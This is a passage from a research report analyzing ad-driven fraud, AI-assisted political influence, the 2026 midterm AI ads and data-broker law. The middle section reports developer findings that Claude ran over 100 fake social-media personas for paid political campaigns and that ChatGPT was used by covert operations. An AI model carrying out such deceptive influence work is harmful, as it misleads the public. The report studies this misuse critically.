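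Meta's experience with advertisers in China suggests that enforcement works but reduces revenue. Banned content, including scams, gambling and pornography, made up about 19% of the company's $18 billion in Chinese ad revenue in 2024. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. A cut of ten percentage points would reduce revenue by about $1.8 billion a year, or $900 million in six months. The six-month loss would be nearly seven times the 0.15% limit for early 2025, which came to about $135 million.

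Much of the Chinese advertising came through large agencies whose accounts had special protection. When Meta's software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days. Other firms rented out these accounts. Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, set up accounts for $30 or less each and ran ads that promised a return of 10% a week. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew dozens of inquiries. Horwitz told those who replied that the ads were a test.

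Meta estimated that its users also faced 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid ad, such as fake dating profiles and Marketplace listings. In one case, a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The hacker did not need ad targeting because the recruiter's friends already trusted her. A former colleague who thought he was dealing with a trusted friend lost C$40,000.

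A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. Neither figure measures how much money victims lost through ads.

### The lawsuits of 2026

The documents led to several lawsuits. In April, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) brought a class action on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C., alleging that Meta had misled users about its role in fraud. Meta replied that the claims "misrepresent" its work and that it would fight them (ConsumerAffairs, *Consumer group sues Meta over alleged failure to curb scam ads*). In May, Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly profits from billions of scam ads (law firm Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, *Santa Clara County Counsel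 Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role*, 2026).

In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* (Washenko, 2026). *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state alleges Meta helped to create such ads as well as profiting from them. That allegation could matter in court because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but not for material they help to create.

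Private plaintiffs have had a harder time. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's AI tools had enabled investment scams on Facebook. He ruled that federal securities law barred the state-law claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*), so the ruling did not depend on whether the tools had helped the scammers. The same month, a judge dismissed another suit over fraudsters' Facebook ads (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). In a third case, two financial professionals said that Meta had let scammers impersonate them in ads for stock frauds, and the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

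### What AI did and what the ad system did

Generative AI plays a small part in these cases, while software that predicts who will respond plays a large one.

| Task | Mail frauds | Scams on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Finding likely victims | Models built on past buyers and victims | Ad auction and personalization |
| Making the message | Form letters | Ads, with AI help available from Meta |
| Getting past checks | Sales staff who overlooked warning signs | Rented accounts and fake documents made with AI |
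| Talking to victims | More letters | People posing as advisers on WhatsApp |

The clearest use of AI by fraudsters is to generate fake documents. Consultants Meta had hired reported that advertisers in China did this in case Meta tried to verify their identities. In Horwitz's test, Meta's own AI systems proposed improvements to his scam ads. The test had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether such improvements bring in more victims.

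Impersonation scams were common before deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice) became cheap. Meta's documents from 2022 already describe fake celebrities and brands as a major problem. Deepfakes may make these scams more convincing, for example by making a celebrity seem to recommend an investment, but the scams worked without them and still rely on the ad system to find an audience.

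AI could lower the cost of fraud most in the conversations that follow a click. In 2022, Meta found a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers and sent millions of messages a week to charm people into giving them money. AI conversations were cheap and persuasive in the political trials, so a fraud ring could use AI for much of the work that people did in the WhatsApp groups.

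How often fraud rings use AI to write to victims is hard to establish, because many of these conversations take place on encrypted apps and victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program is writing to them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse, including scams. These reports can document real cases, but they cover only what each company detected on its own models, so they miss any ring that uses a downloadable model.

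Loss figures have a similar gap, because many victims are ashamed or do not realize they were cheated. In the Epsilon and KBM cases, the Justice Department used payment records to identify several hundred thousand victims without needing them to come forward. Investigators have a harder job when victims send money abroad through a chat app. In the Canadian case, the police traced C$65,000 to Nigeria, but only because the victims had reported the theft.

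## Case reports: political campaigns and covert influence

Political influence is harder to trace than fraud because it leaves at most a secret vote rather than a payment. The case reports therefore draw on a regulator's search of a company's servers, leaked files, AI companies' reports of misuse, and election results. This evidence shows fairly clearly what campaigns and propagandists have bought and built, but it is much weaker on whether any of it changed minds.

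### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook and passed the results to the British consultancy behind Cambridge Analytica. About 300,000 people took the quiz. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on their friends, and Facebook later estimated that the total was as many as 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica advertised that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults and told clients that it could match political messages to personality.

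Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, searched Cambridge Analytica's servers after the scandal broke in 2018 and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It thought the company's claim to hold 5,000 data points on each American adult was probably an exaggeration. The company had combined data from several commercial sources to predict people's political leanings, using standard methods and widely available software, and some employees had worried that its marketing overstated its work. The regulator found no sign that the company worked on the Brexit referendum beyond early dealings with the UK Independence Party.

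Taking the friends' data was an abuse regardless of what the company achieved with it, but a competitor could have bought much of the same capability from data brokers. Firms that sell persuasion have a reason to overstate its power, and people who fear it often repeat the firms' claims as warnings. The next case calls for the same caution, because its main evidence also comes from the seller's files.

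### GoLaxy

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Chinese-language documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, present the pages as evidence of a state-aligned firm that harvests data, builds precise profiles and spreads AI-written propaganda at scale.

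According to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), GoLaxy has profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders, and it appears to track thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* adds that all 117 are Republicans. These profiles could be used for espionage or harassment as well as persuasion, so their purpose cannot be determined from the list alone.

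GoLaxy's plan for persuasion resembles the advertising loop. Software gathers millions of data points from social platforms and turns them into psychological profiles. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, then writes for invented personas, whose accounts are meant to look real and who adapt as their targets respond. Goldstein told The Record that a decade ago he would have sorted people into clusters using 10 or 20 variables, whereas these personas are in theory tailored to one person.

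GoLaxy has no equivalent of the ad auction to find the few people who will respond to a message. A company that works through fake accounts sees mainly what people post in public and has to win each reader's attention itself. Replies and likes also reveal little about what readers believe, so its feedback is poor.

Accounts differ on how much of its plan GoLaxy has carried out. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a system for watching Taiwanese politicians, following public sentiment during elections and running campaigns to divide Taiwanese society. Goldstein and Benson called AI propaganda "operational, sophisticated" in a *New York Times* passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces. GoLaxy denied everything when the newspaper asked for comment. Around the same time, pages began to disappear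 from its website, including a section on its government relationships.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, reports that researchers who examined the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files found them at an early stage of development and apparently not yet running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. Because Western platforms detect accounts that act together, the company had to give up bulk automation and make each account behave like a separate person, which takes more work per account. "Operational" may fit the data collection, but it is too strong for the personas, at least those outsiders have found.

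The deleted pages suggest that GoLaxy had something to hide about its clients. They are no evidence that the personas persuaded anyone.

### The market GoLaxy belongs to

Chinese officials can lose their careers if public anger gets out of control. In 2016 the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding promptly to outbreaks of public anger. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus began buying software that monitors what people say about them online and gives early warning of trouble. Ohlberg finds many competing suppliers, including publicly listed companies, offshoots of state media and spin-offs of research institutes.

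Many of these firms also sell tools for managing paid or volunteer commenters. One product, the "Army Dog" Smart Online Commenter Management System, lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, coordinate the timing of comments and track activity. Another firm's product mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Human workers still do much of the commenting, although suppliers are adding language models.

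A hospital that buys such a system wants to show its superiors that it responded to a complaint. The software can count the comments the hospital's staff posted, and the hospital may never ask whether readers believed them. A large market for opinion management is therefore weak evidence that the products change opinions, because demand would continue even if they didn't.

Most of this business is domestic, but Ohlberg describes more and more local authorities, even in cities with little international exposure, that want to monitor Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there. This work used to depend on a scarce supply of people who wrote good English or Japanese. Language models remove much of that limit, and their ability to translate may matter more to a Chinese city government than their ability to persuade.

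Fake accounts can also do harm without persuading anyone. They can flood a discussion until nobody can follow it, or report a critic's posts in bulk so that the platform takes them down. These operations need little besides volume, so easily generated text helps them more directly than it helps campaigns that try to persuade people.

### Influence for hire and its measured reach

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the replies and decided when each account should comment, share or like, based on the political persona the operator had given that account. The operator ran at least four campaigns for clients with interests in different countries. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of the content went viral, but the operator seemed to prefer steady engagement.

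This firm spread its costs across clients, much as an ad platform does. The accounts and the software that runs them cost the most, so a fifth client would add little expense. A small party or company that could not build such a network can rent part of one. Closing the network also disrupts every client's campaign at once, which makes a supplier a better target for enforcement than any single campaign.

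The persuasive effect was probably tiny. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign's mail, calls and visits persuade one person in 800. If contact with a fake account worked as well, and the accounts reached 50,000 people, the operation would have changed about 60 minds across four campaigns.

OpenAI's reports describe similar contractors, among them Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines whose staff used ChatGPT to produce large numbers of short political comments. OpenAI learned of a much larger operation when a user apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help draft a status report. The operation had at least hundreds of staff, including 300 operators in one province, and thousands of fake accounts on dozens of platforms. It also ran Chinese models on its own computers. OpenAI could see only what one user typed into ChatGPT, so its report covers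 only a small part of the operation.

Investigators often rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (an operation that provokes a policy response or a call for violence). Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

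The scale measures how far content spreads, so an operation that persuaded a few hundred people through private messages would score 1. The low ratings are good evidence that AI has not made these operations popular, but weaker evidence about whether they persuade people. Still, an operation that has to reply to its own posts is unlikely to be persuading many people in public.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

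Legal campaigns are better documented. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, reported in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that by September 4 it had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May. Campaigns had spent just under $80 million on them. The total reached $137 million in October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*) and $187 million in the final count (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Deck credits the final figure to the journalism institute Poynter and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

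Deck adds that the total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies a 2024 figure of at most about $62,000, so the multiple is large mainly because the base was tiny. The true 2026 total is probably higher than $187 million, because Wesleyan's researchers looked for news coverage, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and were less likely to spot well-made videos. Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

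Even so, AI ads were a small part of the election. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all ad spending for the cycle above $7 billion by late October, so $187 million is less than 3% of it.

AI reduced these campaigns' total costs only slightly. The September figures work out to about $490,000 per ad, presumably almost all for airtime. If an ordinary ad costs $15,000 to make, as Hewitt and colleagues assumed, free production would save about 3%. Any larger gain would have to come from making and testing many more versions, or from showing an opponent doing something no camera recorded.

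Some campaigns tried to make the testing free as well. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using Aaru, whose software simulates groups of voters with AI agents and predicts how they will respond to an ad. A survey test costs about $2.50 per respondent, while simulated voters cost almost nothing. But the simulated test is of little use unless its results match the reactions of real voters. Users told Axios that Aaru is good at working out what the voters in an area look like, which is a different skill from ranking ads by how well they persuade.

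The results disappointed the biggest spenders. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Republican strategists who say campaigns are still learning how to use AI after heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race.

His victory is a poor test of deepfakes in particular, because ordinary ads failed to beat him too. According to Wesleyan's figures, only about $56 million of the $185 million spent on ads in that race between September 28 and October 25 supported the Democrat, while the other side spent more than twice as much.

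A companion piece, *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), reports that the data AI companies gathered this cycle will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. If that data records which people responded to which message, the losing side's spending may still help it in 2028.

### Chatbots that text voters

The striking laboratory results came from conversations rather than ads, and in 2026 some campaigns tried AI conversations as well as AI ads. For *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), CBS News interviewed Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. He saw them as a way to make people feel that someone was listening.

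The reply rates come from campaign groups, vendors and, in Tadepalli's case, a secondhand report that he attributes to CBS News.

| Campaign or vendor | People or texts | Share who replied | Longer exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | More than 1.1 million people | About 0.9% | Not given |
| One campaign, as Tadepalli reports it | Not given | 1.7% | 10–20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more |
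| Vector Political, a texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 5–10% | 10–20% of those who replied exchanged 10 or more texts |

The Wisconsin figures, from Wisconsin Public Radio, cover voters the group Defend Our Courts had identified as undecided. These voters were probably better prospects than the general public, but more than 99% of them ignored the chatbot. Vector's figures come from one of its partners, quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He also counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about 1% of the texts sent. His two claims can both be true if each person received several texts.

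At three cents per text, the Wisconsin campaign would have paid about $33,000, or $3.30 per reply. If each reply led to a conversation with the 5 percentage point effect that Chen and colleagues measured a month later, the cost would be $66 per persuaded voter, within their range of $48 to $74. But some replies may have been requests to stop texting. If only 15% became proper conversations, the cost would rise to about $440 per persuaded voter, and the campaign would have persuaded about 75 people.

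Texting avoids the ad auction and its price for attention. The price comes back as silence.

### Why the laboratory effect might not carry over

Tadepalli argues from this record that AI persuasion has not appeared outside studies. Participants in an experiment volunteer their attention, probably hold weak opinions on the subject, and trust the AI as a source, while campaigns have to reach people who don't want to hear from them. Simon makes the same point about attention.

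The evidence for the attention argument is strong. The reply rates above are close to the response to Chen and colleagues' ad on Meta, and Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise its subject. The Spokesman-Review's report on the *Nature* experiments also said the hard part will be getting skeptical voters to talk to the chatbot. But the argument does not cover the general-purpose assistants that people choose to open.

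Distrust seems to matter less, at least once someone is listening. Americans dislike the idea of AI in politics. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Yet the chatbots in Lin's and Salvi's experiments still persuaded people whom the researchers had warned, though a model seems less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased. Distrust probably has most of its effect earlier, by making people less willing to reply, and a covert operation avoids this by lying about who is writing.

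Competing messages are a third explanation, and the one that best fits a national election. They would also explain why Lin's chatbots moved voters less on Trump than on a little-known ballot measure. In the midterms, AI ads competed with the other 97% of advertising, as well as news and conversation. The explanation is weakest where there are few opposing messages, as in an obscure local race or a rumor about a school board. Those cases are the first place to look for AI persuasion, but the evidence Tadepalli cites comes mostly from contests with many competing messages.

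### Polls and undetected operations

Tadepalli's most ambitious evidence compares polls with election results. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, because they did most of the spending. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Comparing the polls with the election results gives only limited evidence of whether the AI ads worked. October polls already include people persuaded by ads in September, so a polling error could reveal only persuasion in the last days. The error could also have other causes, such as turnout or who answers pollsters. Without the AI ads, Democrats might have beaten their polls by five points.

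The expected effect is also too small to detect. At the rate Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television, one vote per $200, $187 million would yield about 935,000 votes. If Republicans spent 90% of it, their net gain would be about 750,000 votes, or 0.7 points of margin if 110 million people voted. Human-made ads would have won most of those votes with the same money. If AI made the ads 20% more effective, AI would account for about 0.1 points of that margin. Concentrating the money in a few close states might raise AI's share to half a point, still far below a four-point polling error.

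The midterms therefore rule out a very large effect but provide little evidence about a modest one. They also do not test the claim that AI argues better than people, because viewers cannot argue with a television ad.

The failed influence operations raise a different doubt, because investigators find the careless ones and might never detect a skilled one. An operation that reached millions of people would have trouble staying hidden, so the absence of any such case is some evidence that none has happened. But an operation that worked through private messages, running a downloadable model on its own computers, could stay hidden for years.

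A whistleblower exposed Cambridge Analytica and a leak exposed GoLaxy, so neither came to light through bad tradecraft on a platform. Investigators then saw internal material, and in both cases the company's capabilities looked less impressive than its claims. Two cases are a small sample, but they support the skeptics better than a long list of operations that platforms caught. They don't show what a future company could do with better models, and GoLaxy's files predate the strongest ones.

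### What the argument about votes leaves out

A deepfake can do damage even if no voter changes sides. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he worries less about people falling for something an AI made than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. A politician caught on video can then claim it is fake, and that claim becomes more believable as fake videos get better and more common.

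The philosopher Cailin O'Connor pointed out that a voter who knows an ad is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it. A survey on vote choice could miss that feeling, and so could an election result, since a candidate can win and still lose the trust of people who voted the other way. These harms would grow with the number of fakes in circulation, and AI makes fakes cheaper to produce.

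### Evidence that could settle it

To support their case, skeptics need a trial that could have detected an effect but didn't. Comparing everyone a campaign texts with everyone it doesn't is impractical. If 1.7% of the people texted reply and 5% of those who reply change their minds, the average effect is 0.085 percentage points, and a reliable test needs more than five million people in each group.

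A campaign could instead let people reply first and then randomly give half of them a persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one. With 10,000 replies, as in Wisconsin, this would detect an effect of about 3 percentage points if everyone answered a later survey. If only one in ten answered, the smallest detectable effect would be about 9 points, so several campaigns would have to pool their results. Turnout is easier to measure because American voter files record who voted, so a test of a chatbot that urges people to vote needs no survey.

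Such a trial would still cover only people who reply to a campaign. Skeptics would also have to show that persuasion fails inside assistants people already use, where no one has to win their attention first. Velez and colleagues have begun this work, using a fixed instruction and one subject.

People who expect serious harm have shown that the tools exist and that AI wins arguments in experiments. They still need a case from outside the laboratory with a comparison group, or an operator's records of real people who replied and then did something they otherwise would not have done. The most useful leak would be a results file. GoLaxy's documents describe what its system is for. A firm with good results would have every reason to show them to clients, because the market for opinion management is competitive.

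## Legal record: limits on data sales and targeting

Epsilon's clients bought lists of likely victims, and the stock fraudsters on Facebook bought ads. Lawmakers have tried to limit both kinds of purchase. Such a rule works only where the purchase is a real chokepoint, which four tests help to judge. Few companies should control the sales, or a regulator will have to pursue hundreds of them. Harmful users should have no easy substitute. A regulator should be able to observe the sales. Lawful users should lose little, or they will fight the rule or lawmakers will fill it with exemptions.

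The supply of personal data does badly on most of these tests. More than 650 brokers have registered in California alone. A harmful buyer needs only one careless seller, and that seller may not know what the data is for. But brokered data also helps companies fight fraud and gives people access to financial services, as Francis (2026) notes in *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*, a review of American law for the Future of Privacy Forum. Nearly every law below has exemptions for uses like these.

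### California's single deletion request

Seven American states have laws specifically aimed at data brokers. According to Francis, most of these laws mainly require brokers to register. California's Delete Act goes further, and Connecticut plans to copy it. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to send one deletion request to every registered broker. The act, reproduced in Zwicky's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026), requires brokers to check the platform at least every 45 days from August 1, 2026, and to delete the data they hold on people who have filed requests.

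More than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. At least 100 brokers had deleted data on 70% of them. That is a large change for those people, but everyone who signed up makes up only about 1.4% of Californians. If sign-ups were spread evenly, a swindler who bought a list of 5,000 Californians would lose about 70 names.

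Sign-ups are probably uneven, because an applicant has to prove residency through a state identity system and then enter an email address and phone number. People who manage this are unlikely to be the ones a swindler most wants to find. The broker Datamasters sold lists of Californians with Alzheimer's disease until a settlement made it stop, as CalPrivacy (2026) reports. The case was narrow, as Inside Privacy's *CalPrivacy Announces $45,000 Fine Against Data Broker for Delete Act Violations* shows, because the regulator charged Datamasters with failing to register.

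Ignoring deletion requests can lead to much larger fines than failing to register. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* puts the fine for not registering at $200 a day, and the fine for not processing a request at $200 a day for each consumer. A broker that ignored all 550,000 requests would in theory owe $110 million for each day of delay. White's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* reports that only 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests a week after the deadline, so the regulator may soon have reason to impose these fines.

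So far CalPrivacy has mostly pursued companies that never registered as data brokers. Its *Board decisions* page lists orders against nine companies under the Delete Act between November 2025 and August 2026. One of them, ROR Partners, was a marketing firm that sold custom audiences, so the act covers more than sellers of names and addresses. A lawyer quoted in AdExchanger's *Pay Attention to the Delete Act* thinks the act may also cover companies that only use other firms' data to target ads, since the regulator interprets "sell" broadly.

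The regulator mostly sees what brokers choose to report. Each year, brokers must declare whether they collect data such as precise location or immigration status, and whether they have shared data with foreign adversaries or AI developers. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some of these filings have been wrong. Independent audits don't start until 2028.

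The act also exempts a good deal of data: public records, information people gave a company directly, and data covered by federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws. In *Unbridled and Underregulated* (2025), the privacy advocacy group EPIC urges states to drop the financial exemptions because credit bureaus also sell things like demographic data. Companies that deal with people directly trade in data too, as CIPL (2026) points out. A separate California law will close part of that gap from January 2027, when a business that receives a deletion request will have to delete data it bought from others as well as data it collected itself (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026).

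Two other states have taken approaches more directly related to fraud. Vermont already bans acquiring brokered data in order to commit fraud, and a 2026 amendment requires sellers to ask buyers who they are and what they want the data for. Buyers can lie, but their answers leave a record, and brokers can no longer plead ignorance because they never asked. New Jersey charges brokers registration fees of up to $1.5 million a year, with the top fee applying to those with data on more than 4.5 million people. At that threshold, the fee is about 33 cents per person, more than the Duke researchers paid for any of their records. Such fees could drive small brokers out of the market, leaving fewer sellers to watch, but they could also persuade small brokers not to register.

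### Sales to foreign adversaries

In April 2024, five months after the Duke study, Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. It bars brokers from transferring sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act. It covers only brokers, so it does not apply to companies that sell data on their own users.

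A broader Justice Department rule covers vendor, employment and investment agreements as well as sales, regardless of who collected the data, and adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries. Its main provisions took effect on April 8, 2025, and requirements to check counterparties and run audits followed in October, according to the Department of Justice's *Data Security*. Most of the limits apply only above set volumes, such as health records on more than 10,000 people or precise locations for more than 1,000 devices. No minimum applies to sensitive data that a seller markets as relating to military personnel, so a Chinese buyer could not lawfully repeat what the Duke team did. Sellers must get buyers elsewhere to promise by contract not to pass the data on to a listed country, but a front company in Singapore could break that promise.

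The rule is stronger than its enforcement. Licata (2026) writes in *Closing the Front Door* that the program has "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. The department once estimated that the program needed about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget request includes no money for it. Licata helped run the program and wants it funded, but the budget figure is easy to check.

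Enforcement of the 2024 act has also been slow. The FTC addressed its plans for the act early in 2026, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). But CPJ describes a January 2025 complaint alleging that Google's ad auctions had sent data to entities in China and Russia. Google denied wrongdoing, and one of the groups behind the complaint said in August 2026 that there had been no substantive update.

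Licata reports that 33 brokers told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" in 2025. California's definition includes any company based in one of the four countries, so some of these deals may have been ordinary business in data that neither federal rule restricts. Even so, the brokers volunteered this on a public form, which suggests they did not expect trouble.

In April 2026 the American military confirmed reports that adversaries had used commercial location data to target or watch its personnel in the Persian Gulf. The Justice Department rule had been in force for a year by then. The episode doesn't prove that the rule failed, because Licata doesn't name the seller and the data may have come from a foreign broker that the rule doesn't cover.

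These limits do little to prevent fraud. A fraud ring in Nigeria or Ohio can buy the same list without breaking either federal rule, unless the Justice Department can show that the ring works for a listed country.

### One broker at a time

The FTC can also sue a broker for unfair or deceptive practices. Bian and colleagues, who studied Apple's tracking limits, describe a case similar to the mail frauds at Epsilon. Ideal Financial Solutions bought the Social Security numbers and bank details of people who had applied for payday loans, then took money from their accounts without consent. The FTC acted against the company and settled with the brokers who had supplied the data.

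More recent cases concern location data. In 2022 the FTC sued Kochava over data that could be used to trace people to clinics and places of worship. Hughes reports in *How AI Is Helping Legal Teams* that Kochava settled in 2026 and must change how it collects, uses and discloses location data. In January 2024 the FTC barred X-Mode and its successor Outlogic from selling sensitive location data. That December it accused another broker, Mobilewalla, of gathering data from ad auctions, including ones it had not won.

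These orders can be strict, but each one binds a single company, and the Kochava case took about four years. Kochava also settled a private class action in 2025, saying it could not afford significant damages. Damages do little to deter a broker that cannot pay them, and its customers can move to a competitor.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, proposed to treat many data brokers as credit-reporting agencies, which federal law allows to sell reports only for approved purposes such as lending or hiring. The proposal would have barred those brokers from selling income or credit data for marketing, including several of the records the Duke team bought. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025. Some states have credit-reporting laws broad enough to support a similar rule, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *What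 States Can Do* (2026).

The withdrawal of the bureau's rule is more regrettable than the rule's obscurity suggests. Deletion requests depend on each person acting, and the foreign-adversary laws depend on where the buyer is. The bureau's rule would have made sales depend on the buyer's purpose, which may be the only difference a broker can see between fraud and honest lending.

### Ad auctions under European law

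European law covers far more than American law. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required every company that handles personal data to have a legal basis for doing so, such as consent. It has no exemption for companies that deal with people directly. Ad auctions are an obvious problem under this requirement because they involve many bidders.

In the best-known case, Belgium's regulator fined IAB Europe, the trade body behind the consent pop-ups on many websites, €250,000 in February 2022. The EU's highest court supported the regulator on the main legal points in 2024. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the fine. It also held that IAB Europe was not responsible for what happened to the data in the auctions. Ireland's regulator, which oversees Google in the EU, opened an inquiry into Google's auctions in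 2019 and had not published a decision six years later.

This enforcement has not stopped the trade in location data. Brokers gave reporters in Belgium and Germany free samples of 2025 data, although both countries had been under the GDPR for seven years. Enforcement is difficult partly because a phone's data passes through an app, an auction and several buyers, some of them abroad, and each can point to consent that someone else collected. CPJ notes that some app developers may not even know that others are harvesting data from their auctions.

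### What happened when Apple changed the default

The best evidence that limits on data reduce harm comes from a decision by Apple. Since a software change in April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By March 2022 only 17% of iPhone users had agreed. The other 83% were in effect out of tracking without having to do anything, while only 1.4% of Californians asked data brokers to delete their data over nine months.

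*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) used the change as a natural experiment. Android phones were unaffected, so areas with many iPhones should have benefited more than areas with few. The researchers estimated each American zip code's iPhone share from phones seen in local shops, using data from a company that tracks phone locations. They then compared fraud complaints before and after the change, through June 2022, among zip codes in the same county. Complaints in high-iPhone and low-iPhone areas had followed similar trends before the change but diverged within about two months after it.

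| Measure | Change for each extra 10 points of iPhone share |
|---|---|
| Public complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | −6.1% |
| The same, including complaints withheld from the public | −5.6% |
| FTC complaints that reported a loss, all kinds of fraud | −1.1% |
| Dollars lost in those complaints | −1.8% |

The drop came mainly in frauds that depend on compromised data, such as identity theft and account takeovers. Complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed. On dark-web forums, posts related to Apple devices fell sharply, and prices for financial data and data from phones rose, which is consistent with a smaller supply. Bian and colleagues call the dark-web evidence suggestive rather than definitive.

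They also studied a change in the opposite direction, Congress's 2017 repeal of rules that would have required internet providers to get consent before sharing customers' browsing history. After the repeal, complaints rose 3.9% to 5.7% more in areas whose providers collected one standard deviation more data than average. The rules had never taken effect, so the repeal removed only the threat of a restriction, but it is reassuring that the result is in the expected direction.

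The 6.1% may be an upper estimate. iPhone owners are richer and better educated than average, and when the researchers allowed for such differences, the effect shrank by as much as half. The study also compares areas with each other, so if fraudsters moved from iPhone users to Android users, areas with more iPhones would improve relative to the rest even if total fraud stayed the same. The rise in dark-web prices suggests that data became scarcer, but it doesn't show how much fraud moved and how much disappeared.

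Bian and colleagues put the saving at roughly $274 million a year, or about 4.6% of the $6 billion in fraud losses reported in 2021. They multiply by the 83% who refused tracking, although the 1.1% effect already reflects those refusals. Without that step, the figure would be $330 million, or $540 million using the 1.8% effect on dollars lost. All three estimates rest on the assumption that no fraud moved elsewhere.

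The study provides less evidence about persuasion than its headline might suggest, because an identity thief doesn't have to persuade the victim of anything. Scams that rely on persuasion, such as fake investments, appear in the FTC's broader data, where the fall was much smaller, at 1.1%. That data also includes the complaints to the consumer bureau. If those complaints made up a fifth of the total, their 5.6% fall would account for the whole 1.1%, and persuasion scams might not have fallen at all.

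Apple's policy does well on the tests because one company controls the setting and can see which apps ask for the identifier. But it cost lawful advertisers heavily, and Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 because of the change. Substitutes for the identifier have also appeared. A military contractor who works with advertising data told CPJ that advertisers "just went deeper into the device", gathering location and other data in other ways. Control by one company also carries risks. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had applied the policy to other companies' apps.

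By contrast, after settling a class action, Google introduced an option in 2026 that it says limits what its ad auctions reveal about a person. Hughes calls the settlement terms "sweeping", but the option is off by default. If Google's users change default settings as rarely as other people do, few will turn it on.

### Europe's limits on targeting

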